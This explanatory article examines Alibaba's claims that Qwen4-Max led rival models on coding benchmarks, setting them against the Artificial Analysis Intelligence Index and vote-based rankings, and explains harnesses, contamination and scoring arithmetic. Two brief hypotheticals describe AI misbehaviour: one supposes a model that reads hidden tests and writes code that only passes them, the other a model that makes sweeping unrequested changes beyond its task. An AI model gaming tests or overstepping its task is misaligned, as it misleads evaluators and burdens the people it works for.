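# Qwen4-Max: Alibaba's benchmark results and the independent rankings

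## What Qwen4-Max is and how coding models are scored

Qwen4-Max is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released on 16 November 2026. Alibaba said at the release that the model outperformed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. On the same day, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests other companies' models, gave Qwen4-Max 43 points on its Intelligence Index, far below the leading American models and three points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Two other outside rankings, by Arena and Vals AI, were more favourable.

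A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, noted on launch day that Alibaba's figures are vendor-reported results, meaning that the model's maker published them. The rankings by Artificial Analysis, Arena and Vals AI are independent results, because none of these organisations helped make the model. A vendor knows which settings suit its model and chooses which scores to show. An independent tester usually applies one procedure to every model, which makes the scores easier to compare but may not suit each model equally well.

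### The model

Alibaba opened a preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November to subscribers of its Token Plan and users of its own apps, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). The general release came five days later. The model accepts text, images and video, and its context window, the most it can take in at once, is one million tokens. Models read and write in tokens, which are units of text about the length of a short word, and companies set their prices per token. The size of the context window matters for coding because a long session fills it with files, commands and error messages.

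Qwen4-Max is a mixture-of-experts model. Many of its parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, sit in separate blocks called "experts", and a routing step selects a few of these blocks for each token. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the main body of the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, with only 71 billion active at a time. Each token therefore uses about 3% of the parameters, which gives the model the capacity of a very large network with the computation per token of a much smaller one.

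Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, came out in August 2026 with the same total parameter count and 95 billion active parameters, according to Park (2026) in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a Korean summary of Alibaba's launch post. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max with open weights, which anyone may download and run, but it has not released the weights of Qwen4-Max. The company promised smaller versions soon, according to *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, but as of 17 November Park had found neither sizes nor a date for them.

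Qwen4-Max is therefore available only through Alibaba's services. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) lists the QwenCloud platform and the apps Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder. Outside testers have to send every task to Alibaba's servers, and they have no fixed copy of the model to retest if a later score differs. The main American models have the same drawback, but Kimi K3.1 Pro does not because its weights are public.

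### The rival models and their versions

AI companies sell their models in families, usually with a name for a model's place in the range and a number for its generation. Both matter when a company claims to have beaten a rival.

Anthropic's range runs from Haiku, the smallest, through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Fable and its restricted counterpart, Mythos, as the company's most powerful models. Even so, Artificial Analysis rated Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1 in October 2026, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so beating Fable 5.1 did not necessarily mean beating Anthropic's best model. Fable 5.1 was also no longer the newest Fable when Alibaba made its claim. Anthropic had announced Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, a week before the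 general release of Qwen4-Max.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as the frontier model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient model for everyday work. The GPT-6.1 generation added a model named Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) describes both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra as attempts to offer flagship-level ability at a fraction of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the GPT-6.2 release to 17 November, a day too late for Alibaba's launch comparisons, which used GPT-6 Astra.

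Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Argon is the frontier model. Google showed it to a limited group of testers on 30 September (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*), and *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced general access on 13 October. Carbon and Hydrogen belong to the same generation. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Hydrogen, a fast, low-cost model, on 12 November.

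Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to Fortune's *Alibaba says its latest Qwen AI model beats Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). The Kimi K3.1 series followed. Moonshot made its first model, K3.1 Pro, by giving K3 a large amount of further training. Some accounts of Alibaba's charts, including Stan's, use only the series name, "Kimi K3.1". Moonshot put the weights of K3.1 Pro on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

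The table lists the versions most relevant to the comparison, in order of release. The dates for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are the latest possible release dates, since Willison's post of 23 October already compares both models with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

| Model | Company | Place in its family | Release (2026) | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Frontier model | September | Keverenge |
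| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Below Opus | Late September | Schenck |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | Everyday model | Late September | Schenck |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Frontier model | 13 October | Kavukcuoglu |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Top of the range | By 23 October | Willison |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Below Fable | By 23 October | Willison |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | First model of the K3.1 series | 23 October | Willison |
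| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI | Lower-cost model | After GPT-6.1 Sol, by 18 November | Keverenge |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Top of the range | 9 November | Anthropic |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Flagship | 16 November (preview 11 November) | TechNode |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Frontier and everyday models | 17 November | Rojas |

### From a coding task to a score

The tests in dispute mostly measure agentic coding, in which a model works through a software task in many steps, running commands and editing files itself. One of them is Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi blog describes as a set of realistic terminal tasks with limited computing resources and strict tests for each task. In a hypothetical task of this kind, the model has to repair a program that imports customer records but crashes on some files.

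The run begins when a program called the harness sends the model a prompt, which is a written description of the fault and the required result. The harness also gives the model tools, such as a command line and a file editor, passes on the model's actions, and limits time, steps or tokens. It prepares a fresh, isolated copy of the project so that every model starts from the same state.

The model's first reply might be a command to list the files. The harness runs the command and returns the output. The model then opens the import script, runs it on a sample file, gets an error message about a date, edits the line that caused it and runs the script again. This may go on for dozens of steps, until the model reports that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit. A harness that cuts off long outputs or allows too little time can make a capable model fail, so any score depends on both the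 model and the harness.

After the model finishes, tests that it could not see during the run check the repaired program. They might give the program new files, some with missing dates, and compare the imported records with the correct ones. If the model could read the tests beforehand, it could write code that passed them and did nothing else. Terminal-Bench 4.0 grades the result as pass or fail, so a repair that handles nearly every file scores the same as no repair.

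Other coding benchmarks grade more than whether code works. FrontierCode 2.0, built by the software company Cognition, tests models on making changes to open-source projects. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the benchmark grades each change using both tests and a rubric applied by a language model, and a change that fails any blocking check scores zero.

Artificial Analysis runs a model three times on each of 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, for a total of 198 runs. It reports pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. A model that repairs the import program in two of three runs scores two thirds on that task, and its overall score is the mean over all 66 tasks. One run is worth about half a percentage point, and a whole task about 1.5 points.

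Chance alone can shift such a score, because a model rarely takes the same steps twice. If the 198 runs are independent, the standard error from repeating the same test is at most about 3.6 percentage points. It is smaller when the model always solves some tasks and never solves others. A gap of a point or two between models on a test of this size is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

The result also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model may reason before it answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro has three levels, low, medium and max, and Willison ran the same prompt at each, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. Higher effort generally takes more tokens and time, and it often raises the pass rate on hard tasks. If one model runs at max and another at medium, their results reflect the difference in effort as well as ability.

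Even if the tests are hidden during a run, a benchmark's tasks or answers may already be in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can let a model recall a solution it should have had to work out. Benchmark makers usually guard against it with a private test set, whose tasks or answers they don't publish. Artificial Analysis classes FrontierCode 2.0 as private and Terminal-Bench 4.0 as not private. Contamination is therefore harder to rule out on Terminal-Bench 4.0, though a high score there is not evidence of it by itself.

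### Composite indexes and vote-based ratings

A pass rate measures how often a model, running in a particular harness, completes a particular set of tasks. A composite index combines the weighted scores of several benchmarks into one number. Version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index uses nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). The coding category consists of FrontierCode 2.0, at 15% of the index, and Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 10%. A ten-point gain on Terminal-Bench 4.0 alone therefore raises a model's index score by one point.

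Alibaba's claim concerned coding, but a model could lead on several coding tests and still rank low on this index, which also includes long office tasks, physics research questions and a test of factual knowledge that penalises false answers. Skill at working in a terminal counts outside the coding category too, because a further 15% of the weight goes to scientific tasks carried out in one. Artificial Analysis describes the index as mainly a test of English text and measures image input separately, so Qwen4-Max gets no direct credit on the index for accepting pictures and video.

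An index score combines different kinds of measurement, so it is not a percentage of tasks solved. Some of its parts are pass rates, one depends on how often a model gives a false answer, and another is a rating from comparisons between pairs of outputs. The weights reflect a judgement about which work matters. Artificial Analysis calls its index the most useful synthesis in existence, but acknowledges that it may not fit every use. Tests that Artificial Analysis classes as private make up 60% of the weight, which limits how much contamination can raise the total and gives the index an advantage over a single public benchmark.

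An Arena score is based on people's votes, so it needs no answer key. People compare the outputs of two models side by side and choose the one they prefer, and a statistical method turns many such choices into a rating for each model. The Elo system used in chess illustrates how this kind of rating works. If model A's rating is *d* points higher than model B's, A's expected share of wins against B is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives about 64%. Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding the same number to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged.

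Votes capture qualities that pass-or-fail tests miss, such as whether a web page looks good or does what the person had in mind. But voters can miss a bug that a hidden test checks for. If two models each build a booking page, voters may prefer the more attractive one without noticing that its form loses every booking made on the last day of a month.

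## What Alibaba said and what its own table shows

Alibaba said Qwen4-Max scored "near the top of coding benchmarks" and outperformed Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to the Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle. The summary line above the article attributes the statement to Anthropic, but this is an editing error, since the article itself names Alibaba.

Stan repeated the claim and credited it to Bloomberg. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) repeated it in nearly the same words, citing no test or score. Chinese reports of the announcement were more modest. 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports the company as saying that the model had continued to improve in key areas such as agents and programming, and mentions no competitor. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen4-Max* (2026) compares the model only with its predecessor.

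The claim could mean that Qwen4-Max beat both rivals on every coding benchmark Alibaba ran, or only that it beat each of them on at least one. "Near the top" could also mean that other models ranked above it. The scores Alibaba published with the launch help clarify what the claim means.

### The launch table

Alibaba published its scores in a post titled *Qwen4-Max: Your New Teammate Has Arrived*. The main chart compares the model with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1, but not with Fable 5.1.

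The post gives results on 16 benchmarks, and Park counted four on which Qwen4-Max came first. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 led on the other twelve. By Alibaba's own figures, Qwen4-Max belongs in this group but does not lead it. Counting first places leaves out the margins, however, so a model that came a close second on the other twelve benchmarks would have the same count as one that came last on all of them.

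Stan gives scores from two of the coding tests. They come from the business site FourWeekMBA, which read them off Alibaba's charts. The dash marks a score Stan doesn't give.

| Benchmark | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

Qwen4-Max leads Opus 5.5 by 1.5 points on DeepSWE. On Terminal-Bench, it trails Opus 5.5 by 11.1 points and Kimi K3.1 by 18.7. These results are all vendor-reported, and a company has little reason to understate its own model's score, so the Terminal-Bench results are fairly strong evidence that Qwen4-Max does not lead in coding generally.

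### What the two coding tests ask of a model

The "SWE" in DeepSWE stands for software engineering. A comparison of GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.7-Max on the website CodingFleet describes DeepSWE as the hardest independent coding benchmark, with 113 tasks that average 668 lines across seven files. The article does not specify which version of the test.

Work on that scale differs from the customer-import repair described earlier, where the model had to find and change one line. Suppose the same program had to accept a second address for each customer. The model would have to change the database, the code that reads the file, the form staff use to edit the record, and the export to the billing system. Each part might look correct by itself but fail because another part still uses the old format. To do well on such tasks, a model has to find all the affected files and keep its changes consistent over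 a long session.

If version 1.1 also has 113 tasks, Qwen4-Max's 1.5-point lead over Opus 5.5 amounts to fewer than two tasks, too few to establish that it is the better model. Its improvement over earlier Qwen models is much larger. MindStudio lists DeepSWE 1.1 scores of 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max and 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max. Qwen4-Max, only three months newer than Qwen3.8-Max, gained another 19 points. Differences in harness or effort setting could account for some of that gain, but probably not most of it.

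Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute created the original Terminal-Bench, which covers a wider range of computer work than writing code. TheRouter's *Qwen3.7-Max Launches with Top Agent Benchmarks* describes version 2.0 as a test of real terminal sessions, file operations and multi-step debugging. CodingFleet also lists installing packages, fixing configurations and chaining commands. A typical problem is a program that will not start because the machine has the wrong version of a library, which the model must work out from an error message about something else. Version 4.0 is also set in a terminal.

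Scores from different versions of Terminal-Bench are not comparable. MindStudio lists 86.6 for Qwen3.8-Max on version 2.1, while Alibaba reports 48.5 for the newer Qwen4-Max on version 4.0. The newer model's score is lower because version 4.0 is a harder test.

*Alibaba lance Qwen4-Max, son nouveau modèle d'IA de base*, on the French site Developpez.com, is a better guide to progress. Its headline credits Qwen4-Max with a 28% higher score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 50% lower token use, but doesn't name the model used for comparison. That model is probably Qwen3.8-Max, because 杨 (2026), in *通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线*, reports that Qwen4-Max used 48% to 49% fewer tokens than Qwen3.8-Max on the same test. If so, Qwen3.8-Max scored about 38 (48.5 divided by 1.28 is 37.9), and Alibaba gained between ten and eleven points in one generation. Qwen4-Max is still eleven points behind Opus 5.5.

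### Whether "Kimi K3.1" is Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Terminal-Bench row contradicts the strong form of the claim only if "Kimi K3.1" in Alibaba's chart means K3.1 Pro, the model Bloomberg named. It probably does, because K3.1 Pro was the first model in its series and had been out for more than three weeks when Alibaba published the chart. Another chart in the same post, which Park reproduced, uses the label "Kimi-K3.1-Pro". Alibaba was evidently testing that model, although this does not prove that both charts refer to it.

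If they do, Kimi K3.1 Pro is well ahead of Qwen4-Max in Alibaba's own figures for one of the best-known tests of agentic coding. A gap of 18.7 points would be about twelve of the 66 tasks that Artificial Analysis runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen4-Max may still have beaten Kimi on DeepSWE or another coding test in the post, in which case the weaker reading of the claim would hold for Kimi.

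The chart with the "Pro" label does put Qwen4-Max ahead of Kimi on code, but it measures something other than completed coding tasks. It compares models by bits per byte, a measure of how well a model predicts existing text. For a text of *B* bytes, the formula is

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that expected each token with near certainty would score close to zero. One that treated all 256 possible values of every byte as equally likely would score 8. Lower is therefore better.

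Alibaba ran this comparison on in-house collections of text in four areas: knowledge, code, question answering, and science and mathematics. It tested Qwen4-Max-Base, which has had its initial training on text but not the training that turns it into an assistant. According to Park, this model had the lowest bits per byte of the five in the chart in all four areas. The others were Qwen3.8-Max-Base, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base and Kimi-K3.1-Pro. Its figures were about 5% to 13% lower than those of the previous Qwen base model. In knowledge, it had 0.486 bits per byte, compared with 0.560 for the previous model.

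Learning to predict code well helps a coding model, but measuring prediction doesn't test whether the model can run commands, respond to error messages or pass hidden tests. The comparison may also have been uneven. The labels for the two Qwen models and the DeepSeek model end in "Base", but Kimi's does not. If Alibaba tested the version of Kimi trained to follow instructions, Kimi was probably at a disadvantage, because that training tends to make a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

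### Where the Fable 5.1 comparison may come from

The launch chart doesn't include Fable 5.1, so the claim that Qwen4-Max beat it must come from somewhere else. It may come from Code Arena's web development ranking, which is based on votes. *Qwen4-Max首批实测，能力第一梯队成本暴砍67%* (一水, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, puts Qwen4-Max sixth in that ranking with 1,750 points, directly behind GPT-6 Astra and directly ahead of Fable 5.1.

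Several details fit. Sixth place in the world is "near the top", Fable 5.1 is the next model down, and Alibaba's Qwen team publicised the ranking on launch day. The timing is tight but possible. 杨's report of the launch appeared at 10:26 a.m. Beijing time and EconoTimes repeated the claim about 70 minutes later, so Alibaba would have needed the Arena result at launch or very soon after.

Other details fit the Arena ranking less well. Bloomberg wrote of coding benchmarks in the plural, but the ranking covers only web development. Most people would also hesitate to call a ranking by votes a benchmark, though companies often use the word loosely. If the ranking was the source, this part of Alibaba's claim rests on an independent result and is more credible. It is also much narrower, because a preference for one model's web pages is weak evidence of which model is better at repairing a database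 or configuring a server.

Alibaba may instead have given reporters scores that it left out of the chart. Or it could have compared its own results with the figures Anthropic published for Fable 5.1, a common practice that means a company doesn't have to run the rival model itself. In either case, the comparison would depend on test settings that readers cannot check.

Someone may also have inferred from the DeepSWE row that Qwen4-Max beat Fable 5.1, since it beat Opus 5.5 there and Artificial Analysis had rated Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.1 in October. That inference is unreliable because the October rating came from an index that covers much more than coding.

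The Arena ranking is the best of these explanations, but nothing connects it directly to the sentence in Bloomberg's report, so the origin of the Fable 5.1 comparison remains unknown. Until Alibaba names the test and gives both scores, that half of the claim is unsupported, though it may be true.

### The demonstrations in the launch post

Alibaba's presentation spent little space on competition with rivals in coding. 一水 observes that the company gave more space to practical work in research, industry, finance and law, and most of that material consists of individual cases.

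In one car manufacturing case, the model helped program the machining of a part and cut the human work from 475 minutes to 24. In another, according to 凤凰网科技, it ran by itself for 48 hours and searched 2.7 million candidate molecules for a new coolant. After four rounds of design, synthesis and testing, the project produced a real material. In a third case, on a drug target for Alzheimer's disease, the model made 454 software tool calls and completed 3,239 computational assessments. The molecule it selected had a nominal binding affinity about 3.6 times that of the starting molecule.

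These cases give a better idea of what a customer might do with the model than a pass rate does. They can't support a ranking, because Alibaba chose them and didn't report any rival model attempting the same work. Readers also can't tell how many similar projects failed.

The post also gives examples closer to software. Alibaba says that Qwen4-Max improved the system it runs on, reducing model costs for data labelling by 10% and speeding up the search for the best solution to a scheduling problem by a factor of more than 14. It also built a physics teaching website over 14 working versions, adding animations and interactive experiments. Alibaba calls this way of working Live Delivery, in which the model hands over a usable first version early and extends it in response to the user's comments.

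### Work360

Alibaba's broadest evidence on practical work is Work360, a benchmark its Qwen team built to imitate complex professional tasks. 杨 says its classification has 26 main fields, 182 subfields and 721 specialisms. The table combines the scores and yuan costs from 杨's report with the dollar costs from Stan.

| Work360 result | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 47.74 | 52.69 | +10% |
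| Average cost per task, in dollars | 4.43 | 1.67 | −62% |
| Average cost per task, in yuan | 26.58 | 11.16 | −58% |

The 10% improvement is relative to the old score. In absolute terms the model gained just under five points.

Outsiders can't check these results because Work360 is an internal test, which the Qwen team designed and on which it reported its own models' scores. To repeat the test, an outsider would need the tasks with all their files, the harness, the effort settings and the grading rules. 杨's account gives the categories but not the tasks or the scoring rules, so it is hard to tell what a score of 52.69 means. For instance, the model could have completed about half of the tasks or earned partial credit on most of them.

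A private test set protects less against contamination when the organisation that holds the tasks also trains the model. Even if no Work360 tasks were in the training data, developers who check the Work360 score each time they choose between two versions of a model will gradually select for whatever raises it. Rival models have not gone through that selection, so Work360 would be a poor basis for comparing them with Qwen4-Max. It is more useful for comparing two Qwen models, though the newer one may still have benefited more from the selection.

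The cost figures are easier to examine, since they depend partly on public prices. Qwen4-Max costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. EconoTimes puts both prices 25% below those of Qwen3.8-Max in Singapore. 杨 reports that the new model also used about 24% fewer tokens at the "Xhigh" effort setting and 35% fewer at "High", for the same performance. If those savings applied evenly to all tokens, the two changes together would lower the cost of a task by 43% to 51%:

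1 − 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.43 at Xhigh, and 1 − 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.51 at High.

The reported reduction of 62% is larger, and the price of cached input probably explains most of the difference. In a long agentic task, the harness resends the whole session history to the model at every step. The provider can store its earlier calculations for the repeated part and charge less for it. Park found that Alibaba had cut this price by 70%, and 钛媒体 gives the new price as low as 0.5 yuan per million tokens, or about seven US cents. A task with many steps consists largely of repeated input, so the deeper discount would have a large effect on the average. Customers who ask short, separate questions would save less.

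The percentage also depends on the currency. 一水 converts $1.50 to about 10.1 yuan, or roughly 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, the new cost of $1.67 is 11.2 yuan, almost exactly the figure in yuan. The old cost of $4.43 is 29.8 yuan, about 12% more than the 26.58 that 杨 reports. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba had charged more for Qwen3.8-Max abroad than in China and has since aligned the two price lists. Part of the saving in dollars would then come from that alignment and not from a more efficient model.

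Some independent evidence makes Alibaba's claim of lower costs more believable. 一水 reports that Artificial Analysis found its own tests cost about 67% less to run on Qwen4-Max than on Qwen3.8-Max. Those tests are different from the Work360 tasks, so the result does not confirm the Work360 score.

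## The Artificial Analysis index and Qwen4-Max's score of 43

Artificial Analysis compares language models, and the companies that host them, on quality, speed and price. Its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, also offers Optima, a service for building custom benchmarks, and a tool that recommends a model to suit a user's priorities. The founders told the podcast Latent Space in early 2026 that the company makes money from business subscriptions and private benchmarking, partly for AI developers, and that nobody can pay for a place in the public rankings. Some of the companies it ranks may therefore also be its customers, which is a possible conflict of interest. However, the company publishes its method, and outsiders can repeat the tests whose tasks are public.

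Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, using the same prompts and scoring rules. The prompts contain instructions but no worked examples. A reasoning model may write as much as its developer allows. Its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each token, is 0.6 unless the developer recommends another value. If a model's service fails, Artificial Analysis retries the request up to 30 times, and it does not publish results affected by persistent failures. Several of the longer tests run in Stirrup, the company's own harness, whose code is public.

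### The nine tests in version 5

Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, less than three weeks before Alibaba released Qwen4-Max. The table describes each of the index's nine tests.

| Category | Test | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce documents for 91 tasks in simulated business projects | 15% |
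| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 office workflows across simulated apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Complete 100 tasks based on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Make 132 changes to open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete 66 tasks in a terminal | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete 70 scientific research tasks in a terminal | 15% |
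| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answer 3,000 factual questions | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer 1,000 expert questions from many fields | 10% |

Many of the scoring rules are strict. On GDP.pdf, an answer has to meet every criterion for its task, and the best model in October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full, managed this only 33% of the time. A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it breaks something it should have left alone, even if it completes the rest of the work. The index leaves out 30 of CritPt's original 70 problems that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. Correct answers on AA-Omniscience make up 10% of the index, and avoiding false ones makes up another 5%.

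AA-Briefcase works differently from the rest. The model gets the files of a business project that runs over several weeks, such as spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts, and has up to 500 steps to produce the documents a task asks for. It has no internet access. Language models then check each document against a list of requirements and compare it with other models' work for the quality of its analysis and presentation. Artificial Analysis combines these judgements into an Elo rating and converts the rating to a share of the available points:

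share = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 led this test in October with a rating of 1812, which gives a share of 0.656 and adds 9.8 points to its index score. Each 100-point increase in Elo adds 0.75 points to the index score.

Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis uses three model families so that no single family's bias decides the result. The judges still include models from the same families as the American leaders, but none from Alibaba. If models score work higher when it resembles their own, Qwen4-Max is at a small disadvantage, but only on AA-Briefcase, which makes up 15% of the index.

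Readers can roughly check a model's total by averaging its scores in the four equally weighted categories. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model designs, gives Mistral Large 4's scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7, which average 26.05. The official total is 26.0. The match is not always this close, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating for the index when it adds the model, while the rating on the website can change later.

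Qwen4-Max's score comes from version 5.0.1 of the index, which has the same nine tests and weights as version 5.0. Artificial Analysis uses the third digit for small revisions. In August, for example, it released version 4.1.1 with newer grading models and an update to one test, and the overall ranking hardly changed (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores from 5.0 and 5.0.1 should therefore be comparable to within about a point.

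Under the 5.0.1 method, models that accept images receive them in some tests, including GDP.pdf and HLE-Diamond. Qwen4-Max's image input can help it on those tests, although the index has no separate vision test.

Scores can't be compared across larger version changes. Qwen3.8-Max scored 56 on the index in August, according to The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, but has 34 on version 5. The index has changed again since Qwen4-Max was released. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)*, the results page for the previous model, now uses version 5.0.2, which replaces Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 4.1.

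### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades a change

The tasks in FrontierCode 2.0 come from real open-source projects, where a maintainer decides whether to merge each proposed change into the code. The benchmark grades a model's change on whether a maintainer would merge it, using the tests, rubric and blocking checks described earlier instead of having a maintainer read each attempt.

When Cognition launched the first FrontierCode in June, it argued that working code is only part of what a maintainer looks for, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). A change should also stay within the scope of the task, follow the style of the existing code and avoid breaking other features. Suppose a model repairs the customer-import program from the earlier example, but also rewrites the whole file reader and renames functions that other programs call. The dates now import correctly,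 so the change might pass a test of the import alone. A maintainer would probably still reject it because the unrequested changes create work and risk.

Claude Opus 5.5 led FrontierCode in October with 46%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each scored 42%. 杨 gives much lower scores for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (28%), Gemini 4 Argon (25.7%) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (25.5%).

Kimi's result is striking because the same model had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%. The two tests evidently require different skills, one for finding a way to make a program work in a terminal and the other for making a limited change that fits someone else's project.

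### The ranking

Schock (2026) checked Qwen4-Max's score of 43 against the Artificial Analysis website on launch day for *Qwen4-Max: Alibabas KI-Modell billiger, doch nicht an der Spitze*, an article on the German site SmartHome Kompass. TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reproduced a chart from the same day with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. The table combines these reports with the October announcement, and each score is listed with the date of the report it comes from.

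| Model | Index score | Date (2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 16 November | TecStudio |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 16 November | Schock |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 55 | 16 November | Schock |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |
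| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 27 October | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen4-Max | 43 | 16 November | Schock |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 34 | 16 November | Schock |

一水 gave Opus 5.5 a score of 59 on 17 November, with GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro unchanged. The extra point could come from the revision to 5.0.1 or from rounding.

Qwen4-Max scores nine points above its predecessor, 15 below Opus 5.5 and 22 below Fable 5.2. It is 11 points ahead of two other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32 in October.

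The text of the October announcement does not give a total for Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model in Alibaba's claim. It lists Fable 5.1 among the ten highest-scoring models, with 60% on HLE-Diamond, the third-best result on that test. GPT-6.1 Sol was third on the whole index with 55, so Fable 5.1 cannot have scored higher. A model in the top ten is likely to have a total above 43, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

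An overall score would not show whether a claim about coding is true. On FrontierCode, Fable 5.1 was outside the top four, so it scored at most about 42%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored no more than Kimi's 67%. Given these limits, Qwen4-Max could have beaten it on either test.

### Where the three points between Qwen4-Max and Kimi come from

A component's contribution to the gap between two models is the difference in their scores multiplied by the weight. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Alibaba's own chart has Kimi at 67.2 and Qwen4-Max at 48.5. The weight is 10%, so the contribution is

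0.10 × (67.2 − 48.5) = 1.87 index points.

Schock reports 67% for Kimi and 48% for Qwen4-Max from independent testers, which gives almost the same result:

0.10 × (67 − 48) = 1.9 index points.

Terminal-Bench thus accounts for nearly two of the three points between the scores of 46 and 43. Those scores are rounded, so the actual gap could be anywhere from two to four points, and Terminal-Bench could account for between about half and nearly all of it.

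The other eight tests make up 90% of the index. Subtracting Terminal-Bench's contribution from each total leaves 39.3 points for Kimi (46 − 6.7) and 38.2 for Qwen4-Max (43 − 4.8). Dividing by 0.9 gives average scores of 43.7 and 42.4, so the two models are about equal on those eight tests.

Chance could account for a difference that small. If a test consists of *n* independent runs, the standard error of its score is at most 50/√*n* percentage points. Multiplying this by the test's weight gives its effect on the index. Terminal-Bench-Science has the largest, up to 0.52 points, because it has only 210 runs and a weight of 15%. For all the tests except AA-Briefcase, whose Elo rating needs a different calculation, the errors combine as follows:

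standard error of the index = √(Σ *w*ᵢ² *s*ᵢ²) ≤ about 0.85 points,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of a test and *s*ᵢ its standard error. For the difference between two models, the limit is about 1.2 points. The full gap of three points is two and a half times as large, so Kimi's lead on this set of tasks is probably real. Without Terminal-Bench, the gap is 1.1 points and the limit on the standard error is also about 1.1. That is too little to say which model is better on the rest of the index.

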